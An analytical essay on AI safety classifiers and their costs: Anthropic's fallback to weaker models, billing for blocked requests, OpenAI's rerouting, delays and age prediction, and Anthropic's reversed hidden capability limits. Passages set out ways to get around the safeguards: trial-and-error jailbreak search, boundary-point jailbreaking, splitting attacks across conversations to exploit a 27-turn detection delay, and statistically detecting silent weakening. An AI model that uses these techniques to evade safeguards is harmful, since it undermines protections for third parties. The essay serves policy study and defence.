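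It makes sense to have developers choose whether to use fallback. Someone reading a chat can see that the model has changed and judge the answer accordingly, but a company may have tested its product with only one model and may prefer a clear failure to an untested substitute. Developers who turn fallback on can name models they have tested themselves or let Anthropic pick the model for each subject, though Anthropic's choice may change as it updates its recommendations.

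### Who pays for a blocked request

In June 2026, Anthropic did not charge for a request that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. By September it had started charging for these blocks in biology, frontier AI development and reasoning extraction, while cybersecurity blocks remained free. Anthropic says the charges are meant "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It chose those three categories because its false-positive rates are lowest there.

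Charging for blocked requests makes it more expensive to search for a jailbreak by trial and error. Anthropic prices Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, so 100,000 blocked attempts of 2,000 tokens each would cost $1,600, which a well-funded group could easily afford. The charge matters more for attacks that use long conversations. At 200,000 tokens each, the same number of attempts would cost $160,000 before any discount for repeated text.

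Anthropic can also charge innocent users for blocked requests, even when the classifier works as intended. It counts a flag from its biology classifier as a false positive only if the content is outside the classifier's scope, which includes dual-use research. If a virologist's legitimate question about such research triggers a flag, Anthropic would therefore count the flag as correct and charge for the block. Many honest researchers could be charged even if the false-positive rate is low.

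If the block comes partway through an answer, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already written, whatever the category. It also charges for the fallback model's answer, at that model's rates. A service can store its processed copy of a long conversation, and reading this copy costs a tenth of the normal input price. A new model has to make its own copy, which costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal price. Anthropic refunds this extra cost through a credit. According to Bricken and colleagues, the credit makes the retry cost what it would have cost if the conversation had been on Opus all along.

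### Why fall back instead of refusing?

Anthropic argued at launch that an answer from Opus is much better for the user than a refusal. That alone would not justify giving it to someone who may be an attacker. The full argument for fallback needs three premises:

1. The danger that Fable adds lies in what it can do and the fallback model can't.
2. People can already get the fallback model's help, so a fallback gives an attacker nothing new.
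3. A weaker answer costs an innocent user less than no answer.

If all three are true, a plain block protects nobody better than a fallback does, and it hurts innocent users more.

The size of the gap between the models depends on the task. Anthropic compared Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, with Opus 4.8:

| Test, with safeguards off | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
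| Turning known flaws in Firefox into a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench, average share of the steps towards an exploit completed | 78% | 40% |
| Finding a new flaw in open-source software and gaining at least some control over what it writes to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Reproducing a flaw from a description of it | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The stronger model is far better than Opus 4.8 at building exploits but only slightly better at reproducing flaws that someone has already described, so falling back to Opus 4.8 hinders an attacker who wants a Firefox exploit much more than one who wants to reproduce a known flaw. In biology, Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", and that Opus 5 cannot help such a user as much.

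Automatic fallback gives users little they could not already get, because anyone whose request Fable blocks can select the weaker Opus 4.8 from the menu and send the same message. Without automatic fallback, an attacker would lose only a few seconds. Opus also keeps its own safeguards when it takes over. The main exception is work that Fable did before the block, such as the first half of an answer or the files an agent has already written, which someone who started with Opus would not have.

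The fallback model may still be dangerous even if falling back to it adds no danger. Opus 4.8 completed 40% of the steps on ExploitBench and sometimes produced a full Firefox exploit. If its help is too dangerous to give to anonymous users, Opus 4.8 itself needs stronger safeguards, because users blocked from Fable could still send their requests to Opus 4.8 directly.

There is good evidence that answering with a weaker model usually lowers performance less than not answering. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that it scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted every block as a failure. No model can score above 100%, so fallback lowered the score by at most 6.8 percentage points and blocking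 by at most 44.4. Whatever Fable 5 would have scored without its classifiers, the loss from fallback was at most about 15% of the loss from blocking.

The gap may be wider on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work with tools, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where its safeguards brought in Opus. If both groups of tasks were equally hard, fallback lost about 23% of what blocking would have lost. This figure is only a rough guide, because the classifiers tended to flag science tasks and the two groups probably differed in difficulty.

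A weaker model's answer can be worse than no answer if it is wrong and the user acts on it. A plausible wrong answer may stop the user from looking elsewhere, which they would know to do if they got no answer. The premise that a weaker answer is better than none therefore depends on telling users about the switch, so that they know to check the answer or find a better source.

### If attackers can download a comparable model

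The premise about availability can also support an objection to classifiers in general. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People who run one on their own computers can leave out the classifiers and train away its refusals, and no provider can see what they ask or close their account. If an open-weight model is as capable as Fable, a serious attacker will use it instead, and Fable's classifiers will mainly burden honest users.

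The objection is convincing for the bypass that Amazon researchers found in June. According to Anthropic, other models could identify the same software flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives. The classifier may have helped to get the export controls lifted, but it can't have prevented much harm if people can get the same help from a free model.

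The objection is much weaker for tasks that only the strongest models can do. Its strength also depends on how far behind the alternatives are, and test results differ on this even for closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 34% of the steps on ExploitBench, less than half of Mythos 5's share. On *ExploitGym*, another test of whether AI agents can turn flaws into attacks, it came closer to Anthropic's previous Mythos model, with 120 working exploits against 157. Both tests ran with safeguards off, so they measure a rival model's capabilities rather than what the public can get from it.

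Even where an open-weight model would be good enough, a large one needs expensive hardware or a hosting company willing to run it. These obstacles may stop an amateur, but they would hardly stop the state weapons programmes that Anthropic gives as one reason for its biology safeguards. The classifiers are useful against those programmes only if Fable can do something that the available alternatives can't.

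How much a jailbreak helps an attacker can change quickly. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks measures what an attacker gains compared with using the tools available at the time. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to Fable. It aims to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to allow many other searches.

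The open-weight objection is therefore a good reason to narrow classifiers as other models catch up. Until then, classifiers can delay attackers while defenders use the stronger model to find and fix flaws. The objection also strengthens the case for falling back to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing, because refusal prevents very little once an open-weight model is equally capable.

### When is an intervention worth its cost?

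Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. If it is, intervening averts an amount of harm D. If it is harmless, intervening costs the innocent user c. The intervention does more good than harm on average when

pD > (1 − p)c

Adding pc to both sides and dividing by c + D gives

p > c / (c + D)

Suppose that losing an answer does an innocent user 1 unit of harm and that stopping a harmful request prevents 1,000 units. Blocking is then worthwhile if p, the probability that the request is harmful, is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If falling back to a weaker model does the innocent user only 0.2 units of harm, roughly what the two tests above suggest, and still prevents 1,000 units when the request is harmful, the threshold drops to 0.2/1,000.2, or about 0.02%. A provider that uses fallback can therefore justify a wider safety margin than one that only blocks, intervening on requests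 that are only a fifth as likely to be harmful.

A fallback does not avert all the harm, however, because the weaker model may still help. D should count only the difference between the harm an attacker could do with the stronger model and with the weaker one. With c still at 0.2 and the stronger model's harm at 1,000 units, the threshold rises as the fallback model becomes more dangerous:

| Harm still possible with the fallback model | D | Fall back if the chance of harm is above |
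|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 in 5,001 |
| 400 units | 600 | 1 in 3,001 |
| 800 units | 200 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 950 units | 50 | 1 in 251 |

When the remaining harm reaches 800 units, falling back no longer justifies a lower threshold than a complete block would, even though it disrupts innocent users less. This harm is a practical concern, since the blogger paddo (2026) reported in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

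The same reasoning applies to refusing to answer. If the fallback model still allows 400 units of harm and the attacker can't get this help elsewhere, replacing the weaker answer with no answer averts those 400 units but leaves an innocent user worse off by another 0.8. Blocking is therefore worthwhile when p is above 0.8/400.8, or about 1 in 501. The best policy is to let the stronger model answer when the chance of harm is below 1 in 3,001, fall back when it is between 1 in 3,001 and 1 in 501, and block everything above that. Fable's cybersecurity route can work this way if Opus 4.8's own classifiers fire only on the more suspicious requests that Fable passes down.

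If the attacker can get the same 400 units of help from an open-weight model, a complete block prevents no more harm than a fallback. A block also hurts innocent users more, so the provider should never choose it in this case.

The rule is hard to apply, partly because a classifier's score is not the same as p. Developers train classifiers on examples that contain a much larger share of harmful requests than real traffic does, so a score of 0.5 may correspond to a real probability far below one half. The rule also concerns the least suspicious requests that a provider flags, which may be much less likely to be harmful than the average flagged request. If one flagged request in a hundred is harmful overall, only one in a hundred thousand may be harmful among those just above the threshold, and flagging those could do more harm than good.

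Besides the loss of one good answer, c includes weaker answers later in the conversation, extra waiting and sometimes a second charge. Some of the harm falls on providers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. D is even less certain. It might be millions of times c for a biological attack, which would justify flagging almost any relevant request, but it may be close to zero for help that other models already give.

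### What a delay of 27 turns means

The calculation so far assumes that the service intervenes before the stronger model has given any help, but in long tasks it often does not. On ExploitBench, Anthropic had Fable 5 try to attack V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model made five attempts at each of 41 flaws in each of two versions of the test, with the patch for the flaw and up to 300 turns to build an exploit. The test records 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 attempts, but took 27 turns on average to do so.

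The detection rate is excellent, at over 99%. The delay is harder to judge, because the average of 27 turns is only 9% of the allowance but may include much more than 9% of the useful work. Anthropic's results do not show how many of the 16 steps the model had completed before it was flagged. The delay may also vary widely, with some attempts flagged almost at once and others after a hundred turns.

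The Firefox results are somewhat reassuring. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the browser's engine but rarely turned this into a full exploit, whereas Mythos 5 usually did. If V8 exploits are similar, the stronger model's main advantage comes near the end of the work, so an early flag would still remove most of that advantage. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 made no progress on four other sets of cybersecurity tasks when its classifiers blocked requests without a fallback. On those tasks, at least, the classifiers seem to have acted before the model did anything useful.

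Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fire consistently on every cybersecurity test. On ExploitBench, this follows only if Fable 5's work in the first 27 turns doesn't help Opus 4.8 complete more steps. Anthropic could check this by having Opus 4.8 take over each attempt when it is flagged, with access to all the earlier work. If Opus 4.8 still completed about 40% of the steps, the delay in flagging would be harmless. If it completed 60%, attackers would keep more than half of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not publish cybersecurity scores for Fable 5 with fallback on, so the effect of the early turns is unknown.

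The first turns of an attack on V8 presumably consist of reading the patch, building the program and making it crash, and a developer who wants to fix the bug does the same. A classifier that flagged requests at the third turn would catch more of the attacker's work but would also interrupt many more people with ordinary crash reports. Waiting for more evidence raises p for the flagged requests but lowers D, because the model has already given some of the help.

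An attacker might also exploit the delay repeatedly. Sticky routing applies only to the conversation in which the fallback happened, so a new conversation starts with Fable again. The attacker could split an attack into small parts and give Fable each part in a new conversation, pasting in the results of the previous part. The classifier also processes the pasted results, so it may detect the attack sooner. If it doesn't, each conversation may look like ordinary debugging, and the provider would have to compare activity across the whole account to see the pattern.

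## Rerouting by topic, emotional distress or account history

A provider can judge the account as well as the request to catch attacks spread over several conversations, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Misjudging an account even once could then affect everything a developer did with the product. OpenAI also changes how ChatGPT answers for reasons unrelated to attacks. It moves some emotional conversations to a model it considers better suited to them and applies teenage protections to accounts whose owners seem to be under 18.

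### Codex and the record of an account

OpenAI decided when to switch from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 based on both the query and the account. Monitors checked first whether each query concerned cybersecurity and then whether it was safe to answer. OpenAI also tracked each account's risk level, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

One test result suggests why an account's history is useful. UK AISI spent 10 hours on the model and found a universal jailbreak. With up to 200 attempts at each forbidden request, the jailbreak worked at least once on 77.8% of them. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, q, then

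1 − (1 − q)^200 = 0.778

which makes q about 0.75%. An attacker would fail roughly 130 times for each success. Real requests vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but someone who has to try that often gives a monitor many chances to notice the account.

The drawback of rerouting whole accounts is that one false flag can affect many harmless requests. Suppose a developer sends 200 harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000. If OpenAI reroutes only the flagged request, the developer gets one weaker answer about every five days. If one flag reroutes the account for a week, about 1,400 requests are affected. Waiting for several flags before rerouting the account helps most people, but it does little for someone whose everyday work resembles an attack, because that person will keep setting off the classifier.

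Codex users seem to have had this problem. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an independent guide to Codex's command-line program, repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user verified their identity or the restriction ended. By April, developers had reported flags on code that handled logins, cookies and network protocols. One was flagged while reorganising a user interface, despite having asked nothing about security. Vaughan adds that GPT-5.2 was stricter about security topics, so someone doing defensive security work might be rerouted and get a refusal instead of a weaker answer. These complaints show what kinds of mistakes the classifier made, but they can't be used to estimate how often it made them.

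In February, a software fault wrongly flagged some more users for cyber abuse. OpenAI appears to have fixed it, and most of those users regained access to GPT-5.3-Codex without having to do anything. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page does not give the cause or the number of accounts affected. It says that legitimate activity "may occasionally be flagged" and that the company expected rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic. Even if that is true, rerouting could still affect all of one developer's work.

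OpenAI started rerouting requests before most users could see it happen. Notices first appeared in an early test version of the command-line program, and the company promised to add them to every Codex product within days. Until then, users had to check the logs. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber reported that Codex became slower and felt different on the afternoon of 12 February, a week after GPT-5.3-Codex was released. The subscriber turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had written the answers. They later reported that the rerouting had returned, even though they had verified their identity.

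Without a notice, developers did not know to check the code more carefully, which made the false positives more harmful. This subscriber happened to notice the difference, but others may have blamed the worse answers on chance or a badly written prompt. Users in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* also suspected OpenAI of secretly testing different models on them. Showing them the reason for the switch might have prevented this suspicion.

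### From rerouting to delays and suspensions

OpenAI's later models rely less on switching. To show how verified access changes GPT-5.5's replies, the company used the example of a request for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The purpose was defensive, to check that a repair had worked. With the default GPT-5.5, the user got a notice that the chat had been flagged instead of a weaker answer.

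In June 2026, OpenAI added a pause to GPT-5.6 when a request or answer looks risky. The user waits while a further automated check runs. If the answer passes, it continues, and if it fails, the user sees "This content can't be shown". A user who doesn't want to wait may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that skips the extra check. OpenAI says this control will never switch models silently, so users now choose whether to fall back.

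After an account has sent a large number of risky requests, OpenAI may run the extra check on everything the user sends to GPT-5.6's two stronger versions, even requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. Activity in Codex can also slow down ChatGPT on the same account, and vice versa. The measure is temporary, but new risky activity extends it, and OpenAI gives no fixed duration.

This is much easier on innocent users than what OpenAI did in February. A developer whose account gets the extra check still receives answers from the chosen model, but later, unless the second check also makes a mistake. OpenAI can therefore apply the extra check to more accounts than it could reasonably move to a weaker model. The first check still stops some legitimate work. In August, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that safety flags had slowed or blocked people reviewing how a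 system stores passwords and keys, or assessing a known flaw in software they used.

OpenAI released its current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both Critical for cybersecurity, its highest level. A Critical model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Both models keep their standard cybersecurity safeguards unless an organisation has the stricter of OpenAI's two levels of verified access and turns it on for the request.

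In the API, those safeguards work by suspension. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that when suspicious traffic to a model rated High or Critical passes certain thresholds, the developer gets an error and may lose access to the model for seven days. If a company builds its product on such a model, one customer can cause all of them to lose access. To avoid this, the company can send OpenAI a separate identifier for each customer, so that OpenAI can suspend only the person responsible, after a human review and warnings. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain, presumably because it has less of a record to examine afterwards.

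OpenAI's plans for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, were similar in Codex and ChatGPT. In September it warned that safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, but it did not mention falling back to a weaker model. For accounts it considers high-risk, it had also expanded what its monitors check so that they could catch abuse spread across conversations. It also relied more on the model's own refusals. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

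OpenAI therefore seems to have largely replaced February's automatic rerouting with refusals, delays, blocks and suspensions. The evidence for GPT-6.2 in Codex is indirect, because OpenAI described the extra check for GPT-5.6 and the pauses for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's help pages still mention that safety messages can report rerouting, so it may continue for some models.

### ChatGPT's router for sensitive conversations

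In the Codex case, the replacement was an older and less capable model. ChatGPT's router for sensitive conversations instead moved people from GPT-4o, an older model they had chosen, to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before it answers.

OpenAI announced rerouting on 2 September 2025 as a safeguard for people in "acute distress". GPT-4o had many devoted users, who had demanded it back when GPT-5 became the default in August. On 27 September, some of them discovered that the router was already running when telemetry, the technical data that the app exchanges with OpenAI's servers, showed that another model had answered some of their messages. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by lex-au, identifies the replacement as gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented.

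Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day that OpenAI had begun testing a system that might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. He compared the system to the way ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to a reasoning model.

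The Decoder pointed out that this covered far more than acute distress. People can write about a funeral, a divorce or an affectionate friendship without being in danger. Most such messages are false positives if the aim is to help people in crisis, but correct detections if the aim is to handle every emotional topic with extra care. The broader aim makes the classifier look more accurate, but it needs its own justification, because the dangers of suicide or psychosis don't explain why someone should lose their chosen model when they talk about a divorce.

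Subscribers complained that they were paying for a choice OpenAI could overrule. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". Users could not turn the router off, and it was hard to tell when it had switched models. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, although many experts and users welcomed the change. OpenAI gave itself 120 days to improve the system.

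Turley's statement only partly addressed the complaint about secrecy, because a user has to suspect a switch before asking about it. The router also decides message by message, so the original model may receive the question "which model are you?" and truthfully name itself, even if another model wrote the previous reply. OpenAI later began adding a "Used GPT-5" note under some replies, with an explanation that a different model had handled the message. The forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth* (2025) quotes the explanation. The note largely solves the problem of detecting a switch, but it doesn't help users who object to the switch itself.

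It's hard to say whether these users got worse answers. One participant in the same thread argued that GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark and flattered people less, and that GPT-4o's storytelling had led some users towards dangerous delusions. The thread's other complaints were about narrative and psychological depth, which benchmarks for science or coding don't measure. A switch mid-conversation may also be jarring even if the new model's reply is good, because the tone changes for one message and then back.

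The best later evidence is about the models rather than the router. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour.

This large improvement makes the router's purpose more plausible, since a message sent to the updated model should get a more careful answer than before. But OpenAI compared two versions of the default model. To measure what the router adds for a GPT-4o user, OpenAI would have to give the same messages to GPT-4o and to the replacement and compare the answers. Even that comparison wouldn't show how users fared afterwards, because an answer can follow every guideline and still cause someone to close the app and talk to nobody.

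### Guessing a user's age

*OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI began a general rollout of age prediction on its consumer plans on 20 January 2026, with the EU to follow. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the general topics they discuss, when they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If the user is probably under 18, OpenAI moves the account to a version called ChatGPT for Teens.

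As OpenAI describes it, ChatGPT for Teens changes the rules and features but not the model, so it isn't rerouting in the strict sense. It may reduce graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or romantic roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. It also has no advertisements. The limits can still affect a user much more than switching models for one message would, because they apply to every conversation.

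Minors are far more common among ChatGPT's users than attackers are, so an age classifier can be right much more often when it flags someone. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the classifier identifies 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 adults, or 45 people. Then 36% of its 125 flags are wrong. A cybersecurity classifier would be wrong in a far larger share of its flags if only one request in 100,000 were harmful, even though the age classifier has a much higher false positive rate. The age classifier may also repeat its mistakes, because an adult who chats late at night about topics teenagers like will probably do so again next week.

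In November 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) described adults who received an email and found their accounts restricted. One asked why their credit card payments had not already proved they were an adult. A card payment is useful evidence, but it proves only that the cardholder is an adult, and a parent may be paying for a child's account. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* found that many people minded the extra step less than having to hand over personal data to correct a chatbot's mistake.

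An adult can correct the mistake with a selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. Italy may require both. Persona, the outside company that checks them, deletes the images within seven days and tells OpenAI only the person's date of birth or estimated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the company then removes the teenage protections and stops predicting that account's age, which prevents the same habits from triggering the error again. Verification isn't available to every account, but adults can verify at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the ordinary version. Anyone can look up their current category in the account settings.

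The three systems differ in how much of a person's use one mistake can affect:

| | Codex, February 2026 | Sensitive-conversation router | Age prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system judges | Requests and the account's record | Messages and their conversation | The account holder's likely age |
| What changes | GPT-5.2 answers | GPT-5 or a reasoning model answers | Teenage content limits apply |
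| How long it lasts | One request, or until the account regains access | One message at a time | Until a new prediction or proof of age |
| Whom it aims to protect | Possible victims of cyberattacks | The user | Users under 18 |
| How a user can undo it | Verify identity | No way at launch | Verify age |

Of the three, the sensitive-conversation router has the mildest effect each time it acts, but it was the only one that gave users no way to stop the rerouting. A GPT-4o user who often wrote about their feelings could therefore be switched to another model repeatedly.

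### Protecting other people and protecting the user

A cyberattack harms people who never agreed to take the risk. An attacker's wish to use the strongest model is no reason for OpenAI to allow it, and a weaker answer is a small inconvenience to an honest developer that helps keep strangers safe. But when ChatGPT moves a distressed adult off GPT-4o, the person who loses the model is the same person OpenAI is trying to help.

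This changes the calculation from the previous section. There, an intervention was worthwhile if p > c / (c + D), where p is the chance that the request is harmful, D is the harm averted and c is the cost to an innocent user. The formula leaves out what a guilty user loses, since an attacker has no claim to help with an attack. A person in distress does have a claim to a good conversation, so their loss has to count as well. If a more careful answer brings someone at risk a benefit B, and everyone who is switched loses c, then switching does more good than harm if

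pB > c, or p > c / B

The two rules are almost the same when the benefit is large. If the benefit is ten times the harm, the required probability is 10% instead of 9%. If the benefit is only twice the harm, the required probability is 50% instead of 33%. The argument for protecting third parties therefore applies fairly well to a suicidal crisis, where a bad answer could be fatal, but much less well to an ordinary sad conversation.

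The harder question is whether the user should decide. Adults know what they want from a conversation and often know whether they are in danger, which is more than a classifier can learn from a few messages. But someone in a manic or suicidal state may be temporarily unable to judge what is good for them. OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to recognise unhealthy emotional attachment to the model. A user who insists on GPT-4o may be expressing an informed preference or showing the attachment that worries OpenAI. If the company treated every such protest as a symptom, no user could give it a reason to change its mind, so it needs other evidence of harm, such as lost sleep or withdrawal from other people.

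The router is easier to justify as a way for OpenAI to reach the few users in danger than as concern for each user it switches. Most people who write about emotional topics are probably in no danger. They lose their chosen model to help protect other people, which puts them in a similar position to the developer with the harmless crash report.

Letting anyone opt out would ruin a cybersecurity safeguard, because attackers would be the first to do so, but it might do much less damage to the emotional router. Suppose the router switches 1,000 users, of whom 50 are at risk and gain 20 units of benefit each, while the other 950 lose 1 unit each. If 600 of the users who are not at risk opt out along with 15 who are, the exemption saves 600 units and gives up 300. If 40 at-risk users opt out with the same 600, it gives up 800 and does more harm than good. It breaks even at 30. The result depends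 on who would opt out, which OpenAI could find out by offering the choice to a limited group of adults. It could also let people decide in advance, when they are well, and reserve switching for clear signs of a crisis.

Users can also leave ChatGPT. A block succeeds if it drives an attacker to a weaker model, but an unwelcome switch does harm if it drives a lonely person to a companion app with fewer protections or teaches them to hide their distress. OpenAI's own interests may make it slow to give this harm enough weight. Users sued the company seven times in 2025 over psychological harm from ChatGPT, and it notices lawsuits far more easily than conversations that users avoid.

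The case for age prediction is stronger. Most people accept that a 14-year-old's wishes should count for less than an adult's when the subject is dangerous dieting or sexual roleplay, so OpenAI doesn't have to show that the child is in a crisis before it steps in. The main objection comes from adults mistaken for minors, who are restricted for the sake of children they don't know and gain nothing themselves. Honest developers restricted by cybersecurity classifiers are in the same position. The arrangement is fair only if adults can get out of it easily. Taking a selfie that Persona deletes within a week may be a small burden for most of them, but it is a much greater one for someone who uses ChatGPT precisely because they don't want to show anyone their face.

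## Weakening answers without telling the user

Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that gave users no sign when it was applied. If Anthropic's system detected a request about building frontier language models (the most capable of the day), Fable still answered under its own name but gave less help than it could have. By contrast, an adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can find this out in the account settings, and a Codex user could find GPT-5.2's name in the logs when that model had handled a request.

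### The original safeguard

Anthropic disclosed this safeguard in one passage of a 319-page system card and rewrote the passage two days later. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the launch, reproduces the original. The safeguard would "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), the infrastructure that spreads training across many chips, and chip design. Users saw a notice when a flagged biology question went to Opus 4.8, but for LLM development, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user".

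The launch announcement didn't mention this safeguard. Anthropic listed three areas its classifiers covered, which were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever a request fell back to Opus 4.8. The promise was literally true because the fourth safeguard didn't involve a fallback, but someone who read only the announcement would have concluded that Fable either answered at full capability or told them about the switch.

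The original passage named three possible methods: "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Prompt modification changes the text the model reads. For example, the service might add an instruction, hidden from the user, to keep the answer general.

A steering vector changes the model's internal state while it works. The probes in Fable's cybersecurity system only read the model's activations, while steering adds something to them:

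a′ = a + s · v

Here, a is the list of activations at some point in the model, v is a list of the same length that corresponds to some behaviour, and s sets the strength. To find v, researchers can average the activations over examples in which the model shows the behaviour, such as giving expert advice on training, and subtract the average over examples in which it doesn't. A negative s pushes the model away from that behaviour.

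Parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction that is added to them. In one common version, the correction to a 10,000 by 10,000 grid of weights is the product of two thin grids, one 10,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 10,000, so training adjusts 160,000 numbers instead of 100 million. The correction takes little storage space, and a service can switch it on only for flagged requests.

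Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Noqta's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5's Hidden Safeguards After Developer Backlash* (2026) gives the traffic figure as 0.05% and cites Fortune, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Fortune's report, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), gives 0.03%, as does the original wording quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

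Three requests in 10,000 is a small share overall, but the affected requests could make up a large part of some people's work. If all of them came from exactly 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations were as active as the average customer, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to 30% of their requests. If they were ten times as active, the share would have been 3%.

### The backlash and the reversal

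Critics found the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling", according to Goldman. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own project to develop an AI scientist, joked that Fable would become "a bit dumb" about the AI part of research on Alzheimer's disease. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had upset developers with unannounced changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, that they said made it worse. That probably made them less willing to trust the company about the new safeguard.

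Anthropic gave way late on 10 June, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts, and said it would keep the restriction but make it visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for each block. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in its changelog. A US export-control order took Fable 5 offline the same week, so users had the visible version for only days before July.

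### Anthropic's case for secrecy

Anthropic explained its original choice in a post for developers, which Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces. Its argument has three premises:

1. A notice shows an attacker which requests the classifier flags.
2. An attacker who knows this can reword a request until it gets through, so a visible classifier has to cover more ground to be equally robust.
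3. A classifier that covers more ground flags more innocent users.

If these claims are true, a hidden safeguard can be narrower than a visible one and affect fewer innocent people. Anthropic also said that a robust visible classifier takes time to get right, so it could release Fable sooner by keeping the safeguard hidden.

Good evidence supports the first two premises. UK AISI developed a method called boundary-point jailbreaking, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on whether the classifier flags it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that this method can find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The method depends on getting a clear yes or no after every attempt.

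An attacker may need only one attempt to detect weakening if there is a notice, but otherwise has to judge from the quality of the answers. Suppose Fable solves a certain training problem 60% of the time at full strength and 40% when weakened. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there, the attacker needs about 95 attempts with each wording of the request.

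The attacker also needs to know how well Fable performs at full strength. One commenter on the essay expected Chinese developers to work out the pattern within hours, while another doubted that people who had never seen the unweakened model do AI research could recognise the weakened version. A large lab could at least compare Fable with Opus 4.8. If Fable were far ahead on other programming tasks but no better at building training systems, the lab would have good reason to suspect the safeguard. Secrecy would therefore slow a well-funded lab down, but probably not stop it. A student with one failed experiment could not realistically detect the safeguard.

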